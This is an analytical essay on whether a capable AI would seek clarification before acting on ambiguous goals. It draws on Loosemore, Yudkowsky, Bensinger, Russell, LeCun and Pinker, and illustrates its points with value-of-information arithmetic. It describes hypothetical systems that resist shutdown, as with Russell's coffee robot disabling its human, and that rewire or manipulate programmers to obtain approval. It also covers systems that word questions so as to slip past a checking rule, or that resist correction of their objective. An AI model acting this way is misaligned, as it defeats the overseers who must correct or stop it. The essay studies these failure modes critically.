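# The claim that a capable AI would ask for clarification before acting on ambiguous goals

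## What the claim says and how to test it

The clarification claim holds that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) system would ask people what they meant before acting on an ambiguous instruction. Critics of AI risk arguments use it to answer several well-known warnings in which a machine causes a disaster by carrying out a badly worded instruction. They argue that a machine intelligent enough to do that much damage would also be intelligent enough to check what the instruction meant.

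Suppose someone tells a household robot to "prepare an omelet for breakfast" but doesn't mention that they avoid cow's milk and like to have drinks on the table before the food. The robot might well make the wrong breakfast, and the natural objection is that it would just ask. The request comes from ADAPT, a standard test in which an AI system does kitchen work for a simulated user with hidden preferences. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses ADAPT to study when an assistant should ask its user questions.

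People raise the same objection to much larger worries about AI. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an AI that people ask to make them smile, and that acts directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry. The objection is that such a smart system would know what they meant. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) gives the objection its most explicit form, a rule that the machine check with its programmers first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, debated versions of the objection with Yann LeCun, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell between 2019 and 2021.

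### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the claim runs like this:

1. A capable system notices that an instruction has more than one reading.
2. It can find out which reading the person meant, because it can ask that person.
3. A question costs little, and acting on the wrong reading may cost a great deal.
4. So the system asks before it acts.

The first two steps concern ability, and it would be odd to deny that a system powerful enough to be dangerous has those abilities. The third step has a gap because it doesn't specify who bears the loss or how it is measured. The wrong omelet is a loss to the person who has to eat it, but whether that loss affects the robot's choices depends on what its builders made it aim at. The argument therefore needs one more premise, that the answer matters to what the system is trying to achieve. Without that premise, a system could recognize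 the ambiguity and have no reason to ask about it.

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the person wants ordinary milk in the omelet and a 0.3 probability that they want oat milk. The right omelet is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0. If the robot cooks at once, it uses ordinary milk and expects 7. If it asks first, it can expect 10. The answer is worth 3, so the robot should ask as long as the interruption reduces the value by less than 3.

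Small changes to the numbers reverse the decision. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, it yields 9. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of ordinary milk expects 9.5 from cooking at once, so it cooks. So does a robot that is only 70 per cent sure but can remake a rejected omelet for a total loss of 2, because it expects 7 from the cases it gets right and 2.4 from the cases it has to redo, or 9.4 in all. The decision also changes if the robot's aim is instead to have an omelet on the table by eight o'clock, worth 10 with either milk. The robot may know exactly as much about the person as before, but the answer no longer affects the payoff, so it won't ask if asking lowers the payoff at all.

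The idea that a machine should weigh questions this way is old. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces it to Eric Horvitz's principles for software that shares work with a user. These told designers to allow for uncertainty about the user's goals and to settle the uncertainties that matter through dialogue, taking into account the burden of asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure called REVOIR. Their assistant forms several guesses about what the user intends and simulates the answers the user might give to a question. It then estimates how much better it could act after each answer, subtracts the user's effort in reading and replying, and asks only if the result is better than acting immediately.

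The missing premise is built into the model. The interaction is a game in which the assistant shares the user's reward function, so a result that is bad for the user is bad for the assistant by definition. This is a reasonable way to design an assistant, but the procedure cannot show that a system with some other aim would ask, since the reason to ask is one of the assumptions.

One of their formal results bears on step three. Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, learning the answer never lowers the assistant's expected result, as long as the question changes only what the assistant knows and not its possible actions or their value. But asking "Shall I turn your whole garden into a henhouse?" also tells the person about the plan and gives them a chance to stop it. If the assistant aims at what the person wants, a refusal saves it from a mistake. If it aims at eggs, a refusal leaves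 it worse off than if it had kept quiet, so it has a reason not to ask.

### Instructions and objectives

An instruction is the words a person gives the system, and an objective is what the system's choices in fact aim at. The two can differ. For example, the instruction may be "make people smile" while the objective is a high count of smiling faces. *Superintelligence 12* answers its own counterargument in a similar way, arguing that the AI does know what people meant, but its goal is to make them smile, not to do what they had in mind when they set that goal. A system could therefore understand what the speaker meant by an instruction without aiming to do it.

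It is still fair to call this a misunderstanding, because the programmers or the training process got the person's meaning wrong. But that error happened while the machine's objective was being formed. Once the machine has the wrong objective, understanding language better lets it describe the mistake but gives it no motive to correct it.

Describing an AI as having an "objective" is also an idealisation. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that nothing physical can perfectly maximise a goal, because the calculation is intractable, and that useful machines may be far from that ideal. She imagines a tidying robot made of a vast number of if-then reflexes, which reliably leaves the house clean but never searches for new ways to do it. Such a robot might ask about the milk simply because asking is one of its reflexes, so it would do what the claim predicts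 for a reason the argument leaves out.

The robot can have two kinds of doubt, which are easily confused. It may be unsure of a fact, such as whether there are eggs in the fridge. If its aim is to serve a person, it may also be unsure of its objective, such as whether that person would rather skip breakfast than eat eggs. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, observes that AI researchers accepted the first kind in the 1980s, when they began to build uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions into their systems, but went on assuming that the objective was perfectly known. He argues that this assumption suits chess, but that a system that recommends medical treatment cannot know in advance what a particular patient, family or hospital prefers.

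Russell points out that uncertainty about the objective makes no difference to a machine's behaviour if no further evidence about the objective can ever arrive, because the machine can average over the possibilities and act as though it had one definite goal. A robot that gives ordinary milk a probability of 0.7 and oat milk 0.3 then behaves exactly like one whose settled goal gives 7 points to ordinary milk and 3 to oat milk. This equivalence breaks down once evidence can arrive. Let pᵢ be the probability of reading i and Uᵢ(a) the value of action a under that reading. The averaging robot expects maxₐ Σ pᵢUᵢ(a), which is 7 here. A robot that hears the answer first can choose the best action for each reading, so it expects Σ pᵢ maxₐ Uᵢ(a), which is 10 here. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and the difference is the value of information.

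In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people define the objective and the machine pursues it as given. In the model he proposes, people's commands and requests are evidence about what they want, as are their choices and even their inaction, and the machine keeps receiving more evidence as it works. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* treats this continuing flow of information from person to machine as the main difference between the two models.

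A system may ask many questions even if no answer from a person can change its objective. A robot whose only goal is to make an omelet by eight will ask where the pan is. A forum reply to Loosemore, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, makes the same point about an AI programmed to bring human brain chemistry to a certain state. The AI might consider advice on how best to do that, but nobody could convince it that it had misread its goal, because remarks about true happiness have no bearing on brain chemistry. Counting a system's questions therefore proves little without knowing what they were about.

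In a sense, doubt about what a person wants is also doubt about a fact. The first of Russell's principles for beneficial machines, as Quanta Magazine reports them, is that the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. That objective stays fixed, but the machine is uncertain what the preferences are. The practical difference is whether learning a fact changes what counts as success. Learning that a person prefers oat milk does so for a robot that aims to satisfy that person, but not for a robot whose objective depends only on time.

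### Four questions

A system can fail to clarify an instruction at several points, and the failures call for different remedies. Four questions tell them apart, and they apply as well to a thought experiment as to a commercial product:

1. Does the system notice the ambiguity?
2. Has it a reason to ask?
3. Does it ask in a way that reveals what the person wants?
4. Does it follow the answer?

To notice that a goal is ambiguous, an AI has to consider more than one interpretation of it. REVOIR uses a language model to propose a handful of possible intentions and score each for how well it fits the conversation so far. A robot that has only encountered households with cow's milk in the fridge may never consider that someone could want another kind. It will then be fully confident and cook without asking, even if its objective strongly favours asking when it is uncertain.

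A system may not ask for clarification because it is already sure, because the user can easily correct it afterwards, or because it is indifferent to the answer, which has no bearing on its objective. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an assistant, REVOIR, on ambiguous factual questions, either treating its first answer as final or letting a simulated user correct it. When corrections were available, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall. This behaviour is sensible, but it looks the same from the outside as indifference, and only indifference supports the proponents of AI risk. To distinguish these explanations, a test has to vary the stakes or the chance of correction and check whether the system's rate of asking changes.

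A question can also be useless. "Shall I start on breakfast?" will probably get a yes and leave the milk undecided. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a variant that chose whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty about the user, whether or not that uncertainty affected the task. The variant came close to REVOIR in correctness on the factual questions when the first answer was final, but it asked noticeably more clarifying questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* adds that a question that looks worthless alone may still be useful because its answer makes a good second question possible. "Is anyone else eating?" settles nothing about the omelet, but the answer may lead the AI to ask about a guest's allergies.

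An AI that asks for clarification may still not follow the answer. A robot might ask which milk to use, hear "oat milk", and pour cow's milk because the carton was nearer. Deference here means letting a person's answer, veto or shutdown command decide what the system does. In the ADAPT kitchen, an assistant that always asked questions satisfied about six percentage points fewer of the user's preferences than the best version of REVOIR, which reached only 56 to 59 per cent. The simulated user always answered truthfully, so the shortfall must come from the questions or from how the assistants used the replies. Real users, whom the experiment did not include, may answer carelessly or change their minds.

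### Three versions of the claim

People who say "it would just ask" can mean three things. The strongest version is that any capable AI would ask, whatever its builders intended, because asking comes with intelligence. Loosemore comes close to this when he predicts that a machine with a dangerously literal goal would most likely detect the contradiction in its own design and modify itself to be safe. One coherent example of a capable system with no reason to ask, even a hypothetical one, would refute this version.

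A more modest version says that an AI would ask if its builders designed it sensibly. Russell's proposal is one example. He develops it through assistance games, models in which a person and a machine both aim at the person's preferences but only the person knows them. Someone can accept this version and still worry a great deal, because it leaves open how hard the sensible design is and whether companies will choose it. Russell wrote in 2022 that developers were building almost all AI systems on the standard model. Chat assistants have since reached a mass public, so whether this still holds depends partly on how companies train them.

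Another version of the claim is that current AI systems do ask for clarification. This can be tested by observation, though the answer may vary with the model, the task and the wording of the request. Developers may have trained their products to ask, so this version could be true even if the boldest version is false. If current systems don't ask, a defender of the boldest version can still say that they are not yet capable enough. It would be more telling to test whether systems ask more, or ask better, as their abilities grow.

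Nguyen-Hien and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence on whether more capable models ask for clarification more often. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, ambiguous questions at different levels of reasoning effort. It sought very few clarifications at any setting above "low", and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers think the models used the extra computation to compose a better answer and did little to decide whether to ask. Reasoning effort is only a rough stand-in for capability, and a small model answering trivia is very different from the systems that worry the proponents.

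## Loosemore's 2014 nanny and the rule to check with the programmers

Loosemore based his nanny on a warning by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, similarly imagined a superintelligence that rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore objects that these stories are inconsistent, because the machine is clever enough that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence could mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this.

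Loosemore made the same case at greater length for the forum LessWrong in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, and readers there in 2015 focused on the word "benevolence". One imagined programmers who write a measure called B001 into the machine but would prefer B002, and saw no reason why the machine would rewrite itself to maximise B002. Loosemore answered that this only restated the position he was attacking. He accepted that the code differed from the ordinary meaning of the word, but thought that no superintelligent machine could coherently ignore the difference.

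### Tiny smiling faces

The quarrel goes back to 2006, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, answered Bill Hibbard's 2001 paper on superintelligent machines with a thought experiment that Loosemore quotes at length. Engineers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and a superintelligent machine then takes the network's output as its motivation. Yudkowsky argued that if the network put a tiny molecular picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person, the machine might tile the galaxy with such pictures. The machine would appear to work well during development and go wrong only after it had become smarter than its programmers. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

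Hibbard's reply confuses the machine's knowledge with the network's score. The machine may know that the molecule is not a person, but its choices depend on the network's label.

Yudkowsky returned to the example in 2011. He argued that even a million training pictures would not settle how the network classifies an object unlike any of them. And if the network somehow rejected every fake, the machine would still make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. Clarifying what counts as a smile would not help in that case, because the programmers wanted happy people and the machine aims at faces. Yudkowsky thought critics such as Hibbard were imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent that reads its own code as a set of instructions and corrects whatever the programmers got wrong.

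### The checking code, move by move

Loosemore replies that this doesn't require a ghost. Another part of the program, which he calls the checking code, could compare the machine's plan with what the programmers now say they intended, and intervene at any hint of a mismatch. Yudkowsky had already made the same suggestion and called it an extremely good idea, but he had warned that if the machine's preferences include something like "maximise the satisfaction of the programmers with the code", rewiring the programmers' brains might fulfil that preference more completely than any change to the code. He added that an instruction to "do what I mean" doesn't escape the problem, because programmers have to write that in code too and can make mistakes in it.

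In Loosemore's telling, the machine plans to fill the universe with smiley faces, its checking code makes it ask the programmers, and they say no. It then decides to abduct them and rewire them so that they say yes. Loosemore objects that a machine required to check before it acts would have asked before rewiring them. He says Yudkowsky let efficiency override every other directive, including the check, without saying so. He thinks the argument would fail with a trivial change to the order of the machine's priorities, making efficiency always a second-class goal.

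Some invented numbers show that the two men are describing different machines. Suppose that ordinary care produces 60 units of happiness and the drip produces 100. In Yudkowsky's machine the programmers' approval is one more thing to score, worth some amount w. Rewiring the programmers costs 10 units of effort. The machine's options then come out like this:

- Ordinary care, which the programmers approve: 60 + w
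- The drip, against their refusal: 100
- Rewiring the programmers, then the drip: 100 − 10 + w, or 90 + w

The machine rewires the programmers if w is more than 10 and ignores them if it is less. No value of w makes ordinary care the best option, because the rewired programmers approve too. Loosemore's remedy doesn't help this machine. If efficiency means saving effort, giving it no weight removes the penalty of 10 and makes rewiring more attractive.

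In Loosemore's own machine, approval is a condition that a plan must meet before it starts. Rewiring the programmers is itself a plan, so the machine has to ask them before it changes their brains, and they refuse. They refuse the drip too, which leaves ordinary care. Loosemore's question about the order of events therefore defeats the rewiring story for any machine that works this way. His longer essay makes clear that he has such a machine in mind, since he wants the checking code to make the final decision on every plan. But he wrongly supposes that reordering the machine's goals would produce it. Moving "get the programmers' approval" to the top of a list of things to achieve gives the machine an even stronger reason to manufacture that approval.

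### The Regret Button

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates how a safety check can fail when it counts only as a score. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until it gets an outcome you have specified. It doesn't understand English, so you give it a photograph of your mother and tell it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and its makers gave a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses it. When you reach for the button, the device therefore selects a future in which a burning beam falls on you before you can press it.

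The Outcome Pump has no mind and can't ask anything, so the story isn't evidence about whether a capable AI would ask. It does show how a device that loses points for complaints can reduce them by preventing people from complaining. A developer who took few objections as a sign of success would make the same mistake as the makers of the button.

Yudkowsky concludes more broadly that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality. If you forbid explosions, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck, and you can't list in advance every value that might matter. A rule to check first avoids part of this difficulty, because people can spot the window in the machine's plan without having to foresee it. But the machine has to show them that part of the plan, since anyone would say yes if it only asked, "Shall I get your mother out of the building?"

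The nanny with the checking rule has the same loophole. It still scores the drip at 100 and ordinary care at 60, so it would score higher if the programmers agreed to the drip, and it words the question itself. "May I begin a treatment that will end unhappiness?" might well get a yes, and the nanny would have followed the rule. (The formal problem of a system influencing the answers it receives comes up again with robots that stop deferring.) The rule also has to define what counts as a plan that needs checking. Requiring approval for every arm movement would make the nanny useless, but exempting small steps might let it assemble the drip through a series of them. These problems make it hard to keep calling a checking rule trivial, though they don't make one impossible to write.

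### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore has another argument, meant to work even for a badly designed machine. He claims that the warnings assume a Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine hardwired with this doctrine cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong, even when it meets evidence that its conclusion is unsound.

Loosemore points out that a superintelligent machine would know a good deal about its own fallibility. It would know that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, that new information can overturn old knowledge, and that limited resources force it to cut its searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the result. So when the programmers protest that the dopamine drip is an error, the machine has every reason to take them seriously. The warnings about such a machine make sense only if it replies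 that it doesn't care. Loosemore finds it incredible that a coherent intelligence could know it was fallible and act as though it wasn't. He also doubts that such a machine could become dangerous. If it ignored plain evidence about the drip, it presumably ignored similar evidence throughout its development, and it would never have learned enough to become superintelligent.

Loosemore thinks the doctrine belongs to designs that apply logic to explicit statements, including statements of goals. He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many weak constraints act on one another until the system settles. The programmers' protest would be one of those constraints, along with everything else the machine knows about people, and no single goal statement could override them all. He counts no working human-level systems of the logical kind and about seven billion of the other kind, since he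 includes human beings.

### Doubt about reasoning, doubt about the goal

Suppose the nanny is 95 per cent sure of its plan when the programmers protest. It may have miscalculated the dose, or misjudged what dopamine does to the brain. A fallible machine should recheck these things, and Loosemore is right that an intelligent one would. But the programmers' complaint is that they never wanted the drip. If the nanny's objective is to do what they intended, this is the best evidence it could get, and it should stop. If its objective is a certain state of brain chemistry, the protest has no bearing on that objective, and the nanny can accept that it has every weakness Loosemore lists and still carry on.

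The commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* who raised the brain-chemistry case proposed calling the assumption "goal infallibility" instead. The commenter also described an AI whose goal is to do whatever its programmers tell it will make people happy. The programmers could convince this AI that it had misunderstood them, and it would change its behaviour, but they could not convince it to listen to the rest of humanity instead. So a person's answers can correct a machine only to the extent that its objective gives those answers a role.

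Another participant objected that this depends on the architecture. Some systems may have no stable goal, and a goal isn't just whatever the code ends up doing, since nobody would say a paperclip machine that crashed had the goal of crashing. That is a fair objection to the idea that every AI has a fixed goal, but it is no reason to expect that an AI's goals would drift towards what its makers want.

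Loosemore defended his doctrine in the same discussion. He reported that Steve Omohundro, whose work on the drives of AI systems he had criticised, readily agreed at a workshop that the doctrine was implicit in the types of AI they were discussing. He also said he meant a machine that knows its programming is lousy and its plan catastrophic, and is hardwired to go ahead regardless. A commenter noticed that this differs from the essay's definition, in which the machine cannot consider that its reasoning went wrong. Loosemore saw no substantial difference, but the argument depends on which definition he uses. A machine that believes it is both fallible and infallible has contradictory beliefs, which an intelligent machine would tend to resolve. A machine can, however, believe its makers didn't want something and do it anyway without contradicting itself, just as a burglar can know that a householder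 doesn't want to be robbed.

He then conceded that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the behaviour in the warnings. He wasn't worried, because he expected a system using them to produce nonsense throughout its development and so never become dangerously intelligent. His argument now rests on a prediction about engineering rather than on logic, and it is much more convincing for some machines than for others. A machine that took every phrase absurdly literally would indeed fail early and often. Yudkowsky's smile machine would not, because its wrong objective needn't give it any false beliefs about the world, and during its development the easiest way to get smiles is to make people happy.

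Loosemore also expects the contradiction to make the machine repair itself. He predicts that it would recommend a swarm design for its successor to avoid instability, not because of human values. But a machine that aims for stability can become stable while keeping the goal it already has.

### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument in his September 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He grants that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, perhaps better than they do. But programmers write the first, much weaker version of the machine, which Bensinger calls the seed, before it has this understanding, and the seed's values guide all the machine's later changes to itself.

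One proposal is to tell the seed to drop those values and adopt ours once it is clever enough to understand them. Bensinger, quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), replies that the programmers would have to code that instruction before the machine understood it, using whatever signs of good values they could think of. Any error in those signs would go on shaping the machine long after it could have recognised the error.

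This is a strong reply to anyone who expects intelligence to supply the motive, but weaker against a checking rule. Stopping to wait for approval requires far less understanding than grasping human values, so a simple machine might manage it. Bensinger's argument shows that programmers have to install such a rule early and get it right, but not that they can't.

Barnett also quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda that bears on Loosemore's seven billion examples. Natural selection, loosely speaking, designed sex for reproduction, and people who learn this do not suddenly find contraception abhorrent. Human minds may well be swarm-relaxation systems, as Loosemore says, yet people understand what the process that made them was "for" and feel no need to comply.

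Once language models could plainly follow ordinary requests, people began to dispute what Bensinger's essay had claimed. Many readers took the title to describe an AI that understands its instructions and doesn't care about them. Barnett argues that the essay warns of an AI that cares too much about the objective its programmers gave it, and is indifferent only to what they meant by it. Bensinger largely accepted this reading and called some of the essay's points false or confusingly written. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his own essay saying that it concerned the complexity of what an AI would have to value, and had never been about what a superintelligence could understand. He also denied in the note that the essay's story was a parable about AI, which a later reviewer of Barnett's post found implausible.

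Barnett distinguishes understanding from having a usable judge of outcomes. In 2023 he thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell people which outcomes are good about as reliably as an average person, but he was explicit that this doesn't make it care about those outcomes. A judge of that kind could be part of the nanny's checking code and catch a bad plan even when the programmers were asleep or had missed their chance to respond. The nanny would still have to stop when the judge flagged a plan.

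Looking back a year later, Barnett wrote that language models usually do what a user means and seldom take a badly worded instruction to a literal extreme. This supports Loosemore's expectation that a capable AI would use context, and his doubt that rigid goal-followers would ever become capable. It doesn't support his stronger claim that even the worst-designed machine would correct itself, because OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 to follow instructions.

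### Four ways to build the nanny

Everyone in this debate agrees that a superintelligent nanny would notice the gap between its instruction and its plan. They disagree about whether it would have a reason to ask, how it would ask, and what it would do with the answer, all of which depend on how its builders made it.

| What the nanny is built to do | Has it a reason to ask? | What does it do with a refusal? |
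|---|---|---|
| Raise a measure of brain chemistry | Only about the means | Works around it |
| Score points for approval | Only if it can get a yes | Changes the programmers, if it can |
| Raise the measure, but start nothing without a yes | Yes, because the rule requires it | Drops the plan and looks for another that will pass |
| Do what the programmers meant | Yes, when it is unsure | Learns what they meant |

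The nanny in the third row is the best version of Loosemore's checking code, and his critics' rewiring story fails for that nanny. The first two rows are equally coherent, and intelligence alone does not move a machine from one row to another. When a reader asked Loosemore about an AI that nobody had designed to have empathy, he compared it to a bridge built with no attempt to use materials that could hold a person's weight. He thought such cases were outside the discussion, because the warnings concern machines whose designers did their best. On that view, his nanny asks because competent engineers built it to ask.

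The nanny in the third row also has a conflict between its goal and its rule. It still rates the drip above everything the programmers will allow, so its safety depends entirely on the rule, and it has a reason to look for gaps. One of Loosemore's critics in the same discussion remarked that a safety feature has to override the machine's ostensible purpose, as an off switch does. The nanny in the fourth row has no such conflict, because a refusal helps it do what it is trying to do. Its builders must instead work out how to make a machine pursue a goal that neither they nor the machine can yet write down.

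## Russell's exchanges with LeCun, Pinker and Mitchell, 2019 to 2021

Loosemore's defence of his nanny assumes competent engineers, so it depends on what engineers will actually build. Russell and his critics argued about that and about what intelligence includes. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, thought nobody competent would build a powerful machine without safeguards. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought a machine that wrecked the world because of a badly worded request would not count as intelligent.

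In the 2019 Facebook thread, Pinker's discussion of existential risk, and the written accounts of Mitchell's debate, no critic says that a capable AI would ask for clarification, though their replies are easy to read that way. They rely on the designers to get the objective right, or on the machine to understand it.

### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun posted a link on Facebook to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence does not produce that drive, they argued, any more than horns do. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the argument that followed.

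A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI with almost any goal would find power and survival useful. If its goal were to make as much money as possible on the stock market, for example, it would resist shutdown because it couldn't make money while off. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

Russell supported Olds with an example about fetching coffee. He described a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities, and the agent collects rewards. In Russell's model, the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell emphasised that nobody had given the agent hatred, a desire for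 power or a survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 0.001 chance that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot's expected value is 0.999 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The difference is tiny, but the model has no penalty for pressing the button.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution. He said people might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore these dangers could protect itself in many other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. If there is a 0.01 chance that people destroy the robot for attacking the human, pressing the button is worth only 0.99, and the robot leaves the human alone.

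Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and compared this to arguing that 2 + 2 might not equal 4 because one of the 2s could have been a 3. He had claimed only that pressing the button is optimal in the model he defined. He also found Zador's alternatives frightening, since a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

Zador is right that the conclusion holds for every probability, "however small", only because pressing the button has no downside for the robot. But in his version the human's safety depends on how well other people can retaliate. If the chance of retaliation falls to 0.0001, the robot goes back to pressing the button.

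The coffee robot also has nothing to clarify. Russell wrote its full objective into the model, so no reply from the human could change what counts as success, and asking "May I switch you off?" could only hurt its chances. The example doesn't show that a robot uncertain about its user's wishes would behave this way. LeCun and his allies therefore asked why anyone would build a robot without that uncertainty or some other protection.

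### Cars without brakes

LeCun said that he understood the argument but that it applied only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them moronic objectives. He said engineers could put safeguard terms in the objective and would be incompetent not to include a way to add more when the machine misbehaved in unforeseen ways. He compared adding these terms to the way education and law adjust the drives that evolution gave people. He likened worrying about machines without safeguards to warning that cars without brakes would kill people.

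LeCun also replied that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, so people could switch it off then. But the robot could harm people before it delivers the coffee, and some goals, such as making money on the stock market, have no natural end. LeCun also proposed building a second machine only to neutralise the first. He expected it to win because he thought specialised machines beat general ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was trying to summarise both sides, took Russell's concern to be that such machines would have weapons and could have the wrong values themselves. LeCun thought of them as police with authority only over AI systems.

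Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, agreed that it would be odd to give a system the goal of fetching coffee and the ability to kill people without also giving it priorities, so that it could understand that coffee isn't worth a human life. Of all the contributors, she came closest to saying that the machine would understand what people meant, but in her account the designers have to make it do so. She called aligning machines with human values a research challenge, but was optimistic about it.

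Richard Mallah told her that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Russell replied that people already build machines that are not aligned with human values "all the time". His examples of the standard model, in which the objective is fixed and known, were social media systems that maximise clicks and photo-labelling systems that minimise the total number of errors. He saw no hope of working out the correct values in advance and putting them into the machine. Years later, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he was still correcting critics who thought he wanted to do that, replying that nobody he knows of in the field believes there is a single universal set of values to install.

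LeCun's mechanism for adding terms to the objective relies on people noticing that something has gone wrong and then changing the machine, whereas a clarifying question would come before the machine acted. The machine may also have a reason to resist the change. If engineers discovered the coffee robot's button and wanted to add a term that forbids pressing it, the robot's expected reward would fall from 1 to 0.999, so its present objective would give it a slight reason to stop them. LeCun pointed out that engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, while laws and education can only influence people from outside. That makes correction easy for a machine that can't interfere, but Russell was worried about machines that can.

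### Facebook's clicks

LeCun gave his employer, Facebook, as an example of how people fix bad objectives. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also acted against clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared.

Russell thought Facebook's platform proved his point. It was not especially smart, but it was powerful because it reached billions of people for hours a day, and the company had given it the wrong objective. He assumed that the system was still optimising some fixed objective, and added that the public couldn't switch it off because it belonged to a corporation whose own fixed objective was profit. LeCun called the story unremarkable, saying that people correct bad side effects when they emerge, as they do with laws and contracts.

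The Facebook example supports Russell and LeCun on different points. Facebook's engineers were neither stupid nor careless by the standards of their industry, so LeCun can't assume that competent people will choose a good objective the first time. But the engineers did change the objective, and the system did nothing to stop them. The example is weak evidence about whether a capable AI would ask for clarification. Russell later said that such algorithms don't know that human beings exist, so a critic can reply that this one was far too simple to work out what its designers meant by clicks.

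LeCun suggested they might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives, must do so when bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to train small changes through simple interaction. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objective was both bad and impossible to modify. He also argued that almost no existing AI system was autonomous, because developers trained the systems in advance to optimise an objective and the systems then did their tasks without referring to it again.

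Bengio thought that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk with humanity's existence. He also worried about how long people would have to correct a mistake. Weak agents' errors have limited, local effects, but as agents become more powerful, the damage grows and the warning time shrinks. This is a serious problem for a safety plan that waits for bad effects to appear. Bengio liked Russell's idea of building in uncertainty, so that a machine would act conservatively and avoid actions that might hurt people.

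### One goal or many

Pinker and Russell discussed existential risk in June 2020 on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*. Pinker, like LeCun, rejected the idea that an intelligent machine would want power for its own sake. He said that his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution shaped it to protect the colony.

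Pinker rejected the scenario in which a machine harms people as a side effect of pursuing its goal, such as giving people tumours to find a cure for cancer or flooding a town to control the water level behind a dam. He called these stories self-refuting because they need idiotic designers as well as an idiotic machine. Carmakers want more than speed, he argued, so they also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He thought no one would give an AI system one sketchy goal and control over the planet's infrastructure without testing it first.

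Russell answered that it makes no difference how many goals a system has. Several goals together still amount to a ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether that ranking matches what people want. A list of a thousand goals could easily omit a million things nobody thought of. His example was the colour of the sky. No list of human values mentions it because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset to find it orange with pink stripes. He said an optimiser will usually push the things its objective omits to extreme values if that helps with the things it includes.

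Suppose an office cooling system has two goals, a comfortable temperature and a low electricity bill. If faster fans always save a little on refrigeration, the system will run them at full speed through every meeting, because its goals don't include low noise. The manager can add a limit on noise, but the system will then exploit another omission, perhaps by letting the air become stale. Pinker's car avoids this problem because it has only the features its makers gave it and doesn't search for new ways to reach its destination.

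Pinker still thought the scare stories were too far-fetched to count among the failures engineers ordinarily guard against. He agreed that engineers should "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything. Russell doubted that testing would be enough. He said Intel had run billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuitry. To test a powerful AI the same way, engineers would have to simulate the world and all the ways the system might use it.

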